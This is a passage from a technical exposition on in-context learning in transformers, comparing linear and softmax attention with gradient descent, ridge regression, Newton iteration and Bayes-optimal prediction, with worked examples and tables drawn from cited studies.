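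The first move in the proof by Mahankali and colleagues connects this result to the Bayesian explanation. Write $\hat w_{\text{layer}}$ for the weight vector that the layer in effect applies to the query, and $\hat w$ for the ridge solution with the Bayesian penalty. Then the pretraining loss is

$$\text{loss}=C+\mathbb E\,\|\hat w_{\text{layer}}-\hat w\|^2,$$

where $C$ does not depend on the layer. Minimizing the loss thus pushes the layer toward the Bayes-optimal predictor, as it would any network, but this layer cannot get all the way there. The layer passes over the examples once and can only form combinations of $\sum x_ix_i^\top$, $\sum x_iy_i$ and $\sum y_i^2$ with fixed coefficients, and ridge regression needs the inverse of $X^\top X+\lambda I$.

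A symmetry argument shows which combination is best. If every output in a prompt changes sign, the ridge solution changes sign too, and the flipped prompt is as probable as the original. The terms in $\sum x_ix_i^\top$ and $\sum y_i^2$ do not change sign, so they are uncorrelated with the ridge solution and can only add error. The best remaining choice is $\hat w_{\text{layer}}=\Gamma X^\top y$ for some fixed matrix $\Gamma$, which is one preconditioned gradient step from zero. Finding $\Gamma$ is an ordinary linear regression of $\hat w$ on $X^\top y$. For task weights with prior variance $\tau^2$ in every direction, and $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ as before, the result is

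$$\Gamma=\big[(n+1)\Sigma+(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\lambda)I\big]^{-1},\qquad\text{where ridge regression has}\qquad (X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance of the inputs. When $\lambda=0$, this is the preconditioner of Ahn and colleagues. When $\Sigma=I$, it reduces to the step size of Mahankali and colleagues, $\eta=1/(n+d+1+\lambda)$.

Ridge regression inverts the $X^\top X$ of each prompt, but the layer has one fixed matrix for all prompts. The optimal matrix therefore uses the average of $X^\top X$ over pretraining, $n\Sigma$, and adds $\Sigma+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)I$ to allow for prompts that differ from the average. Ahn and colleagues describe the trace term as a regularizer that matters most when prompts are short and inputs vary a lot.

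The preconditioner therefore encodes the pretraining distribution, but only part of this information is a prior in the Bayesian sense. The penalty $\lambda$ contains information about tasks and noise, as in ridge regression. The covariance $\Sigma$ describes the inputs, and the Bayes-optimal predictor does not need it because it can compute $X^\top X$ from the prompt. The layer cannot compute the inverse, so it uses $\Sigma$ to compensate.

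Changing the task prior also changes the preconditioner. In their theorem for unequal input variances, Mahankali and colleagues draw the task weights from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. The same calculation then gives $\Gamma=\Sigma^{-1}/(n+d+1+\sigma^2)$, which no longer includes the trace of $\Sigma$.

The Bayesian and learned-algorithm explanations are compatible for this layer. The layer computes one step of gradient descent because, among the functions it can compute, this one is closest on average to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

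The limited set of functions available to a linear-attention layer can affect what it learns more than the pretraining tasks do. Mahankali and colleagues also consider pretraining on nonlinear functions, such as neural networks with random Gaussian weights. Under mild conditions, including a distribution of functions that doesn't change when the inputs are rotated, the best linear-attention layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression. The Bayes-optimal predictor for random neural networks is very different from ridge regression, but the layer can approximate either one only by a multiple of $X^\top y$. Finding gradient descent on a linear model inside such a layer is therefore poor evidence about the kind of task it was trained on.

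### How far one step falls short of ridge regression

In the earlier case of a single input variable, with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.25 and standard Gaussian inputs, the optimal step size for prompts of two examples is $1/4.25=0.235$. On the example prompt, the optimal layer estimates the slope as $4.7/4.25=1.106$, while ridge regression gives $4.7/5.25=0.895$. The layer's estimate even exceeds the least-squares slope of 0.94, because its divisor stays at 4.25 while the inputs 1 and 2 have a sum of squares of 5, compared with an average of 2 in pretraining. For inputs 1 and 1, the layer's divisor is too large. Ridge regression would divide by 2.25, so the layer's slope is only about half the ridge slope.

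Averaged over tasks, inputs and noise, the optimal layer's squared error in each weight is

$$\frac{d+1+\lambda}{n+d+1+\lambda}$$

when the prior variance is 1. A predictor that always answers zero has an error of 1. The table compares the layer, with its step size optimized separately for each prompt length, with ridge regression for one input variable.

| Examples in the prompt | Error of the optimal linear layer | Error of ridge regression |
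|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.529 | 0.230 |
| 10 | 0.184 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Both errors go to zero as prompts get longer, but their ratio grows toward $(d+1+\lambda)/\lambda$, which is 9 here. The gap widens with more dimensions. In the standard set-up of Raventós and colleagues, with 8 dimensions and 16 examples, the optimal layer's error would be 0.37, and ridge regression's would be about 0.033, roughly an eleventh of that. Without noise, least squares makes no error once there are as many examples as dimensions, while the layer's error is still $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$, or slightly more than a half when $n=d$. A single linear layer cannot come close to the near-perfect results of Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer.

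### Whether training reaches the optimum

Gradient-based training may not find the best weights, because the loss is not convex in the weights. With one input variable, the layer computes the slope $ab\sum x_iy_i$, where $a$ scales the values and $b$ scales the match between keys and queries. The loss is a constant plus a multiple of $(ab-\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the optimal step size, so every pair with $ab=\eta$ is optimal. But the gradient is also zero at $a=b=0$, where the slope is zero whatever the examples are. Training that starts at $a=0.1$ and $b=-0.1$ and follows the gradient exactly converges to that point.

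Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) prove in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that training from a suitable random initialization avoids such traps. They assume one linear-attention layer, noiseless linear tasks with standard Gaussian weights, and Gaussian inputs whose covariance is the same in every prompt. They also assume that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, on the exact expected loss, as if there were infinitely many pretraining prompts. The layer then converges to a global minimum, and Ahn and colleagues confirm that this minimum has the same structure as their own.

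Real training uses finite steps and random batches, which the theorem does not cover. Von Oswald and colleagues tested training of this kind on a single linear-attention layer. They used Adam, a standard optimizer, and noiseless tasks with 10 dimensions and 10 examples, drawing new tasks at every training step. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, with its step size tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss and nearly identical predictions. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the construction closely enough that averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. Agreement in the weights is much stronger evidence than agreement in predictions, but the weights can be compared directly only because the layer is so simple.

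The trained layer also fails where the formula says it should. With long prompts, its estimate of the task weights is roughly

$$\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i\approx\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'w,$$

where $\Sigma'$ is the covariance of the inputs in the test prompt. If the inputs are twice as large as in pretraining, $\Sigma'=4\Sigma$ and the predictions are about four times too large, however many examples the prompt contains. Least squares would be unaffected. Zhang and colleagues prove that the layer tolerates several other changes in distribution but not this one. Training on prompts with many different input covariances doesn't cure it, since the layer still has only one preconditioner. They found larger transformers with softmax and nonlinear components to be more robust, especially after training on varied covariances, which suggests that those networks correct for the prompt's own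 inputs in some way that a single linear layer cannot.

How much of this carries over to softmax attention depends on the length of the prompt. In the 10-dimensional experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, a single softmax layer could not match one gradient step. They point out that adding a second attention head, which computes its own weighted average in parallel, can approximately restore linear attention when the scores are small, because then $e^s\approx1+s$ and the second head can subtract the constant. A long prompt can also make softmax attention approximately linear. For Gaussian inputs, weighting each $x_i$ by $e^{x_i\cdot q}$ shifts their average from 0 to exactly $\Sigma q$ in the limit of an infinite prompt, so a softmax average of the outputs tends to $w^\top\Sigma q$, which is linear in $q$. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this kind of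 limit to compare training softmax attention on finite prompts with training linear attention on infinite ones. The convergence argument of Zhang and colleagues extends to the infinite-prompt linear case.

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) uses a similar limit to show that a single softmax head, with suitable weights, points in the direction of one gradient step on the expected squared error. The paper also calls this a "one-step Bayes estimator", which somewhat overstates the result. After infinitely many examples, a Bayesian would know the task exactly, but the head's output is proportional to $w^\top\Sigma x$, which has the right direction only when the inputs have equal variance in all directions. The result also relies on chosen weights, so it shows only what such a head can compute.

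### When the average task is not zero

All of the optimality and convergence theorems above assume that the task weights have mean zero, so gradient descent from zero starts at the prior mean. Xie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent*, study a Gaussian prior with a non-zero mean $\mu$ and find that linear attention no longer matches one-step gradient descent. They prove an upper bound on the number of heads that a linear-attention layer needs in this problem. In experiments, they observe a persistent performance gap to one-step gradient descent, which they say extra heads cannot remove.

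The one-variable case shows why. Let $\mu=3$, with two examples per prompt and the other settings as before. Gradient descent that starts from 3 only needs to estimate the task's difference from the average, so its best single step has the same expected error as in the zero-mean case, 0.529. A linear-attention layer with a zero in the query's output slot cannot add the constant slope 3. It can approximate the constant with a multiple of $\sum x_i^2$, but that sum varies from prompt to prompt. The best combination of $\sum x_i^2$ and $\sum x_iy_i$ has an error of 5.03.

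To fix this, Xie, Yuan and colleagues propose adding a trainable initial guess to the query token, which supplies what the construction of von Oswald and colleagues needed to handle a non-zero $w_0$. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025), reviewing earlier constructions, notes that a single layer followed by a small feed-forward network can also take one step from a non-zero starting point.

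This result is a problem for the claim that attention is gradient descent, but it fits the Bayesian account well. The Bayes-optimal predictor also starts from $\mu$, as the earlier formula for a general Gaussian prior shows. A layer with a learned initial guess can approximate this predictor, since the guess can encode the mean of the task prior and the preconditioner its spread. Xie, Yuan and colleagues also report that initial guesses help two language models on a text-similarity task, though that setting is very different from linear attention.

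### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, address a broader class of tasks and a different kind of network. In their set-up, pretraining draws a task family from a finite list, such as linear functions or sums of fixed nonlinear ones, then a function $f$ from that family, and then noisy examples. The risk of a predictor is its expected squared distance from the true value $f(x)$, averaged over prompt lengths. They split it as

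$$\text{risk}=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[(\text{prediction}-\text{posterior mean})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f(x)\mid\text{examples})\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}.$$

This is the same split of squared loss that explained why pretraining leads to the posterior mean, without the output noise. The Bayes gap depends on the network, so better pretraining or a better architecture can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains even with the ideal predictor, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

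For instance, with two examples and one input variable, the optimal linear layer had an error of 0.529 and ridge regression had an error of 0.230. The posterior variance is therefore 0.230, and the Bayes gap is the remaining 0.299. The identity also holds for bad predictors. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1, of which 0.230 is posterior variance and 0.770 is Bayes gap. Wakayama and Suzuki say that the identity is standard for squared loss. It can be used to measure how close a network's outputs are to the Bayesian ideal, but it doesn't show that any network is close.

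The theorem that bounds the Bayes gap applies to what they call a uniform-attention transformer:

$$\text{prediction}=\rho\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i,y_i),\;x\Big).$$

A feed-forward network $\phi$ turns each example into $F$ features, attention averages them with equal weights, and a second network $\rho$ combines the average with the query. Equal weights are reasonable because the examples are independent given the task, so the Bayes-optimal predictor ignores their order. Unlike the linear layer, this network can apply a nonlinear function, such as a matrix inverse, to the average.

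Suppose that it trains on $P$ prompts of length $n$. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected Bayes gap is at most

$$F^{-2\alpha/(d+1)}+\frac{F}{nP}+\frac1P.$$

The first term is the error from approximating the Bayes-optimal predictor with $F$ features. It shrinks faster when that predictor is smoother, as measured by an exponent $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The other terms come from finite pretraining data. With the best choice of $F$, the first two terms together shrink like $(nP)^{-2\alpha/(d+1+2\alpha)}$. For $d=8$ and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is 2/11, so halving this part of the bound takes about 45 times as much data.

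A separate theorem bounds the posterior variance for any architecture. If each new example lowers the relative likelihood of every wrong task family by some minimum amount on average, and there is a limit on how often misleading examples occur, the posterior settles on the true family exponentially fast. After that, the remaining variance is no greater than the error that the best possible predictor for that family would make on the family's hardest function. The proof resembles Xie, Liang and colleagues' 2021 argument for latent concepts, but it separates identifying the family from learning the function within it.

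Wakayama and Suzuki also trained a softmax transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks, for which they could compute the exact posterior mean. The Bayes gap generally fell as the number and length of prompts increased. After enough pretraining, the network's error closely followed that of the Bayes-optimal predictor for the mixture, and about three examples were often enough to identify the task family. They take these results as support for the general trend, but not as evidence that the exponents in the bound are exact.

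The result is therefore narrower than the word "provably" in the title suggests. The bound assumes that inputs and task functions are bounded, which strictly excludes the Gaussian test bed. It also assumes that the Bayes-optimal predictor changes smoothly with the examples. The bound applies to the parameters that minimize the training loss, and it does not establish whether gradient-based training finds them. Wakayama and Suzuki list standard softmax attention as an unsolved case, because its weights depend on the prompt.

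The bound is also an average over prompts from the pretraining distribution, so it does not limit the error on every individual prompt. Repeating every example in a prompt five times changes ridge regression's answer, as shown earlier, but not the network's, because the network averages its features. Exact repeats have probability zero when inputs are continuous, so they do not affect the average, but a user could easily type a prompt that contains them.

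A network can reach the minimum of its pretraining loss and still be far from Bayes-optimal, as the single linear layer does. The layer's Bayes gap is still 0.299 after unlimited pretraining on two-example prompts. Only a network that can compute a wider range of functions can reduce this gap, and the most obvious way to build one is to add layers.

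## Depth and looping as a limit on computation

A single linear-attention layer takes a gradient step because that is the closest it can come to the Bayesian answer. Panwar and colleagues suggest that, similarly, transformers in general appear to run gradient descent because it may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference that their capacity allows. If so, a network with more layers should come closer to the Bayesian answer and behave less like a few steps of gradient descent.

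Panwar and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and do not run an experiment to test it. They point out that gradient descent on a convex problem gets closer to the optimum with more steps, and that earlier work found shallow transformers close to gradient descent and larger ones close to Bayesian inference. They also cite Mingard and colleagues (2021), who found that gradient descent and Bayesian inference give strongly correlated answers for a range of deep networks. That finding concerns gradient descent on a network's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about steps inside a forward pass.

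The theorem of Mahankali and colleagues implies the hypothesis for one layer of linear attention. In deeper networks, how closely the network approximates the Bayesian answer is a separate question from whether it does so by gradient steps.

### The value of an extra gradient step

Take the earlier case of one input variable and two examples per prompt, where the ridge penalty is 0.25. Let $s=x_1^2+x_2^2$. One gradient step from zero multiplies $X^\top y$ by a constant. Two steps, with sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, multiply it by

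$$\eta_1+\eta_2-\eta_1\eta_2\,s,\qquad\text{whereas ridge regression multiplies it by}\qquad\frac{1}{s+0.25}.$$

With two steps, the multiplier can fall as the inputs get larger, as it does in ridge regression. Each further step raises the multiplier's degree as a polynomial in $s$ by one, so it can follow $1/(s+0.25)$ more closely. The table gives the lowest average squared error these steps can reach in estimating the slope, both when each step has its own size and when all steps share one.

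| Gradient steps | Error, separate step sizes | Error, one shared step size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 0.429 |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.389 |
| Ridge regression | 0.230 | 0.230 |

Taking three steps, each with its own size, cuts the Bayes gap to about a third of its one-step value. In this example, depth has the effect the hypothesis predicts, though progress slows after the first step or two.

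### From gradient descent to least squares

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied transformers of many sizes. They began with constructions that use softmax attention and ordinary feed-forward networks. These constructions combine four operations that a single layer can approximate: copying, multiplication, division and linear combination. For instance, a layer can multiply by using the curvature of GeLU, a common nonlinear function $g$ in feed-forward networks. For small $a$ and $b$, the difference $g(a+b)-g(a)-g(b)$ is roughly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,ab$.

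With these operations, a fixed number of layers can take one gradient step on one example, using hidden vectors whose length is proportional to $d$. A fixed number of layers can also add one example to a ridge regression. This takes hidden vectors with length proportional to $d^2$, because the network has to store a $d\times d$ matrix. The update relies on the Sherman–Morrison formula, which corrects an inverse without computing it afresh:

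$$(A+xx^\top)^{-1}=A^{-1}-\frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1+x^\top A^{-1}x}.$$

On the earlier prompt (1 → 1.1, 2 → 1.8), $A$ starts at the penalty of 0.25, so its inverse is 4. The example with input 1 lowers the inverse to 0.8, and the example with input 2 lowers it to 0.190. Multiplied by the noise variance, these become 0.2 and 0.048, the same posterior variances we got by applying Bayes' rule to one example at a time. A network that ran this construction would carry out a learning algorithm and exact Bayesian updating at once.

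Akyürek and colleagues then trained transformers on prompts of 40 noiseless examples in eight dimensions. The best network in a search over sizes had 16 layers, four attention heads and hidden vectors of length 512. They compared its predictions with those of nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, ridge regression and least squares. Least squares was the closest by far, with a squared difference below 0.01 per dimension at almost every prompt length. When the prompt had fewer than eight examples, the network's predictions agreed with those of the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is the Bayesian answer for this prior.

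The 16-layer network cannot be running the ridge construction one example at a time, because 40 examples would need at least 40 layers. When there were few examples, its predictions were also not exactly linear in the query, whereas those of every linear-regression method in the comparison were.

Further experiments added noise and varied both the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$. At every setting, the network best matched ridge regression with the Bayesian penalty, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This is stronger evidence than the noiseless match, because ordinary least squares has no penalty to adjust. The network's procedure, whatever it is, incorporates the prior and the noise of its pretraining tasks.

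Smaller networks, again without noise, behaved differently:

| Layers | Closest reference method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though not a close match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Hidden size had a similar effect. Networks came close to ridge regression once the hidden vectors had length 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional ones. These lengths are far below the $d^2$ (64 and 256) used in the construction, so trained networks use their hidden vectors more efficiently than the construction does.

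Akyürek and colleagues describe these changes as phase transitions between algorithms, but a single algorithm could produce them. Without noise, the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty is zero, so a network that resembles ridge regression shrinks its weights too much. Gradient descent also does this when it stops early, as can other iterative methods. A network with two to four layers might therefore be running the same procedure as a deeper one, but for fewer steps. Akyürek and colleagues did not compare their networks with several steps of gradient descent over the whole prompt, which would have been the natural way to check.

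To look for intermediate results inside a trained network, they also froze it and trained small networks, called probes, to recover $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights from each layer's hidden vectors. On a 4-dimensional problem, $X^\top y$ became recoverable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. Probes of a control network, which had learned a single fixed task and so didn't need in-context learning, were much worse at recovering $X^\top y$. This order fits an algorithm that summarizes the data before solving for the weights, but it doesn't help identify which algorithm, since gradient descent and ridge regression both need $X^\top y$. Nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, whereas the constructions store both quantities linearly.

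### Condition number and the number of steps

With several input variables, a single prompt already contains different curvatures. These are the eigenvalues $s$ of $X^\top X$, which set the earlier factor $1-\eta s$ by which a gradient step multiplies the error in each direction. Suppose the curvatures range from 1 to 10. A step size above 0.2 makes the error grow in the steepest direction, but small steps hardly reduce it in the flattest. The best compromise is $\eta=2/11$, which multiplies the error by 0.82 in the flattest direction and by −0.82 in the steepest. In general, the best fixed step size shrinks the error by a factor of

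$$\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1},\qquad\kappa=\frac{s_{\max}}{s_{\min}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. At 0.82 per step, it takes 23 steps to bring the error down to 1%. A ridge penalty helps, because it adds $\lambda$ to every curvature and so brings the ratio closer to 1.

Newton-type methods are much faster because they use the curvature itself. One version, often called iterative Newton or Newton–Schulz, improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S=X^\top X$ (or of $X^\top X+\lambda I$, for ridge regression):

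$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2.$$

The matrix $I-M_kS$ measures how far $M_k$ is from the true inverse, and each iteration squares it. The weights are $M_kX^\top y$. If the first estimate is $M_0=\eta I$, $k$ iterations give exactly the same weights as $2^k$ gradient steps. On the example prompt with $\eta=0.1$ and no penalty, the successive slopes are 0.470, 0.705, 0.881 and 0.936, which gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps.

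The next table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the error to 1% in every direction. The condition number of 29 is approximate. It comes from applying a large-matrix formula for the curvatures to the standard set-up of Raventós and colleagues with 16 examples.

| Method | $\kappa=10$ | $\kappa=29$ | $\kappa=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fixed step size | 23 | 67 | 231 |
| Gradient descent, best sequence of step sizes | 9 | 15 | 27 |
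| Iterative Newton | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A 12-layer transformer that took one fixed-size gradient step per layer would therefore leave a large error on many prompts. Separate weights in each layer let the step size differ between layers, which reduces the error considerably, but not enough at $\kappa=29$.

A construction that converges with depth can still need many layers to get close to the solution. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* stacks softmax heads so that each takes another gradient step, and shows that the stack approaches the best linear predictor for long prompts. Its experiment used eight layers with a step size of 0.01 and compared the output with eight exact gradient steps. If the inputs have unit variance, eight such steps cover only about 8% of the distance to the solution.

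### Evidence for a faster method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured how quickly a trained network's predictions converge across its layers. They trained a 12-layer transformer as Garg and colleagues had, on noiseless linear tasks with 20 variables and up to 40 examples. They then froze the network and trained a separate linear readout on each layer to get a prediction from it. For each layer, they found how many gradient descent steps, and how many Newton iterations, gave errors most similar to that layer's.

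Between layers 3 and 9, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers made little change to the predictions, because these already almost equalled those of least squares.

A harder test used inputs with variance 100 in half the directions and variance 1 in the other half. The directions changed at random from prompt to prompt, so no fixed preconditioner could correct for them. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, more than the table's 231, plausibly because a prompt of 40 random examples has a larger condition number than the distribution it comes from. The transformer still performed like 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as with equal variances.

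Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k+8$ layers, with hidden vectors of length proportional to $d$. Each position $t$ stores $Mx_t$ next to $x_t$. An attention layer that uses $x_t$ as the query vector, and $Mx_j$ as both key and value, computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Mx_j\cdot x_t)\,Mx_j=MSMx_t,$$

which is the product that the Newton update needs. This explains how attention can beat gradient descent. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the keys always hold the original inputs, so each layer adds one power of $S$. Here the keys and values both contain the result of earlier layers, so the highest power roughly doubles with every layer.

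*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that two attention layers can perform one Newton iteration of matrix inversion, even without softmax or feed-forward networks. With ReLU layers added, the transformers can approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes instead of a number. The number of layers needed grows only logarithmically as the required error shrinks.

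These results count against the claim that deep networks use gradient descent, but they fit the broader idea in Panwar and colleagues' hypothesis. If capacity limits how well a network can approximate the Bayesian answer, training should favour whichever method gets closest within the available layers, which for most prompts isn't one gradient step per layer.

### Why layer-by-layer error does not identify an algorithm

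Newton's method can pass through the same estimates as gradient descent, so a match between one layer and one Newton iteration doesn't show which method the network runs. The evidence is how fast successive layers progress, and many methods progress quickly. Fu and colleagues found that their network kept pace just as steadily with BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the curvature from successive gradients. They therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also acknowledge that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) found a variant of gradient descent that achieves second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly. However, they found that conjugate gradient, a faster relative of gradient descent, converged more slowly than the transformer.

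The construction also does not explain the measured speed. It performs one Newton iteration per layer, whereas the trained network progressed at about three. Three iterations raise the highest power of $S$ roughly eightfold, but a linear-attention layer can at most triple the degree, because it multiplies three quantities that depend on the prompt. Softmax and feed-forward networks are not bound by this limit, and a trained layer may use them to approximate the inverse differently. Unlike the network in the experiment, the one in the proof uses ReLU attention instead of softmax, and every position can attend to the whole prompt.

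In *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers on a nonlinear problem, predicting smooth random functions of five variables. The Bayes-optimal predictor for their prior, a Gaussian process, is kernel ridge regression. It solves $(K+\lambda I)a=y$, where $K_{ij}=\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2v^2)$ measures the similarity of two inputs and $v$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then predicts the output for the query by summing the query's similarities to the example inputs, weighted by $a$. The transformers' predictions approached those of kernel ridge regression layer by layer.

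Yan and colleagues compared each layer with the successive estimates of five iterative solvers. Deeper layers generally matched later iterations of all five, and the late layers matched each solver about equally well. The solvers all converge to the same answer, so any network that reaches the answer will resemble all of them near the end. Yan and colleagues conclude that this similarity supports the idea that the network refines its answer gradually, but does not show which solver it uses.

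Another concern is that the new readouts trained on each layer might do some of the computation themselves. Yan and colleagues tested this by putting readouts on a network with random weights, where they were close to useless at every depth. Applying the network's own final readout to earlier layers gave noisier errors but much the same trend. The refinement therefore happens in the network, though these controls don't identify the algorithm it uses.

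The network did worse than kernel ridge regression with the penalty from pretraining when the test examples were cleaner than those in pretraining, and better when they were much noisier. Yan and colleagues suggest that limited depth may act like early stopping and add extra shrinkage, as it may also have done in the shallow networks of Akyürek and colleagues.

### Looped transformers

An iterative method repeats one rule, so a network that runs one may not need different weights in every layer. A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly, and the number of passes sets its depth. Zhang and Cao (2026) summarize the main earlier results in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that looped transformers did about as well as standard ones at in-context learning, with far fewer parameters. Gatmiry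 and colleagues (2024) showed theoretically that looped transformers still implement gradient descent for in-context linear regression.

Looping saves parameters by sharing weights across passes, but it can require more passes to reach the same error. In the table for one input variable, three steps with a shared size had an error of 0.389, about the same as two steps with separate sizes.

Extra passes at test time are meant to improve a looped network's answers, but they can make them worse, even if the network is perfectly trained. In the one-variable case, the best shared step size for two passes is 0.185, which gives an average error of 0.429. A third pass with the same step size raises the average error to 0.461, and a fourth raises it to 1.26, which is worse than always answering zero. Most prompts benefit from the extra passes, but in about one prompt in 220, $s$ exceeds $2/0.185=10.8$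 and each pass increases the error. These rare prompts come to dominate the average. Training for only two passes favors large steps because the training loss doesn't include the errors they cause in later passes.

Normalization can make a fixed step size safer. In kernel regression, the largest stable step for the plain iteration falls sharply as prompts get longer. Softmax divides each row of the kernel matrix by its sum, and Yan and colleagues found that this keeps the largest stable step nearly constant. Normalization did not reduce the number of iterations. To reach an error of $\epsilon$, their construction needs a depth proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ if the penalty grows in proportion to prompt length. With a fixed penalty, as in the Bayesian formula, their bound on depth also grows with the number of examples, and in their experiments longer prompts needed more layers.

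Zhang and Cao prove that training one layer and then looping it can work for classification. Each example has a label $y_i=\pm1$, given by the sign of $w^\top x_i$. Write $z_i=y_ix_i$, so that a weight vector $\theta$ classifies example $i$ correctly when $\theta^\top z_i>0$. Their loss on the prompt is the average of $e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$. Dividing its gradient by the loss gives a softmax average, and a step against it is

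$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}z_i}{\sum_i e^{-\theta^\top z_i}}.$$

A softmax layer computes this exactly if $\theta$ provides the query vector and the examples provide the keys and values. The examples that $\theta$ classifies worst get the most weight. This algorithm needs the softmax, which earlier made linear regression awkward. The softmax also limits the length of every step to $\eta$ times the length of the longest $z_i$, so extra passes cannot blow up as they can in linear regression when inputs are large.

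Zhang and Cao analyzed mathematically what happens when the layer is trained to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent, and proved that it converges to this normalized form instead. The looped network keeps working as the number of passes grows, and under mild conditions on that number, its error on new data is of order $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. They also cite Geiping and colleagues (2025), who showed that repeated passes through a trained block can help transformers at test time.

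As the number of passes grows, the weights approach the direction of the fixed-length vector $\theta$ that maximizes the smallest value of $\theta^\top z_i$. This is a well-known classifier, but it need not be the Bayesian answer. Suppose that the prompt gives $z_1=(1,0)$ and $z_2=(0,3)$ and that all directions in the plane are equally probable beforehand. Any direction between 0° and 90° fits both labels, so the posterior is uniform over that range and its mean points at 45°. The looped network would approach 18° because its result depends on the length of $z_2$, which has no effect on the label. More passes bring the network closer to the end point of its algorithm, which is Bayes-optimal only if the algorithm and the prior happen to agree.

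### How the task prior decides whether depth helps

The value of depth also depends on the tasks. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, compare shallow and deep linear-attention networks with the same limit on the total information they can pass from the examples to the query. A one-layer network makes all its measurements of the task at once, while in a deeper network, what one layer measures can depend on the previous layer's result.

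For a Gaussian task prior, they prove that this flexibility gives no advantage. The posterior covariance formula given earlier does not contain the outputs, so an early result never changes which measurement would be most useful next. In their experiments, one-layer and multi-layer networks reached about the same loss.

This seems to contradict the earlier table, where extra gradient steps gave steady gains and the prior was also Gaussian, but the prompts differ. Raj and Reddy let the number of examples go to infinity and increase the noise to match, so $X^\top X/n$ is the same for every prompt and one fixed preconditioner is enough. With two examples, $X^\top X/n$ varies widely between prompts. Raj and Reddy cite Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2026), who found a similar benefit from depth when the input covariance changes between prompts.

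Depth does help in their limit if the prior has a tree structure. A tree with three levels has seven input variables and eight tasks, and each task uses only three of the variables. All tasks use the first variable. The sign of its weight determines which of two variables comes second, and the sign of the second variable's weight determines which comes third. A deep network can measure one weight per layer and follow the branch, whereas a one-layer network must spread its measurements over all the branches. On a tree with eight levels, trained deep networks had a lower error than the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute.

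To check that the deep network followed branches, the researchers replaced the keys in its later layers with keys it had computed for a different task. The error became large when the two tasks split near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. Replacing keys with those from a nearby task, or only in the last layers, had little effect. This intervention shows that the results of early layers control what later layers search for, which a comparison of errors does not show.

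The trained networks still performed worse than the simple branch-following strategy. Raj and Reddy ruled out short prompts and small feed-forward networks as causes, but left open whether a different architecture would perform as well as the strategy. Until someone answers that question, the claim that a network comes as close to the Bayesian answer as its capacity allows remains unproven for networks with more than one layer.

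## Experiments that vary the number of tasks and the length of training

A network with enough layers can come close to ridge regression, but it can also learn to recognize the tasks it trained on. Which it does depends on how many tasks it sees in pretraining and how long pretraining lasts.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues tested networks against the memorizing predictor and ridge regression in their standard test bed, with eight dimensions and up to 16 examples. Their base network had 8 layers, hidden vectors of length 128 and two attention heads. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts, which makes 128 million prompts. They varied the number of pretraining tasks, $T$, up to $2^{20}$. To compare the network with a reference predictor, they averaged the squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

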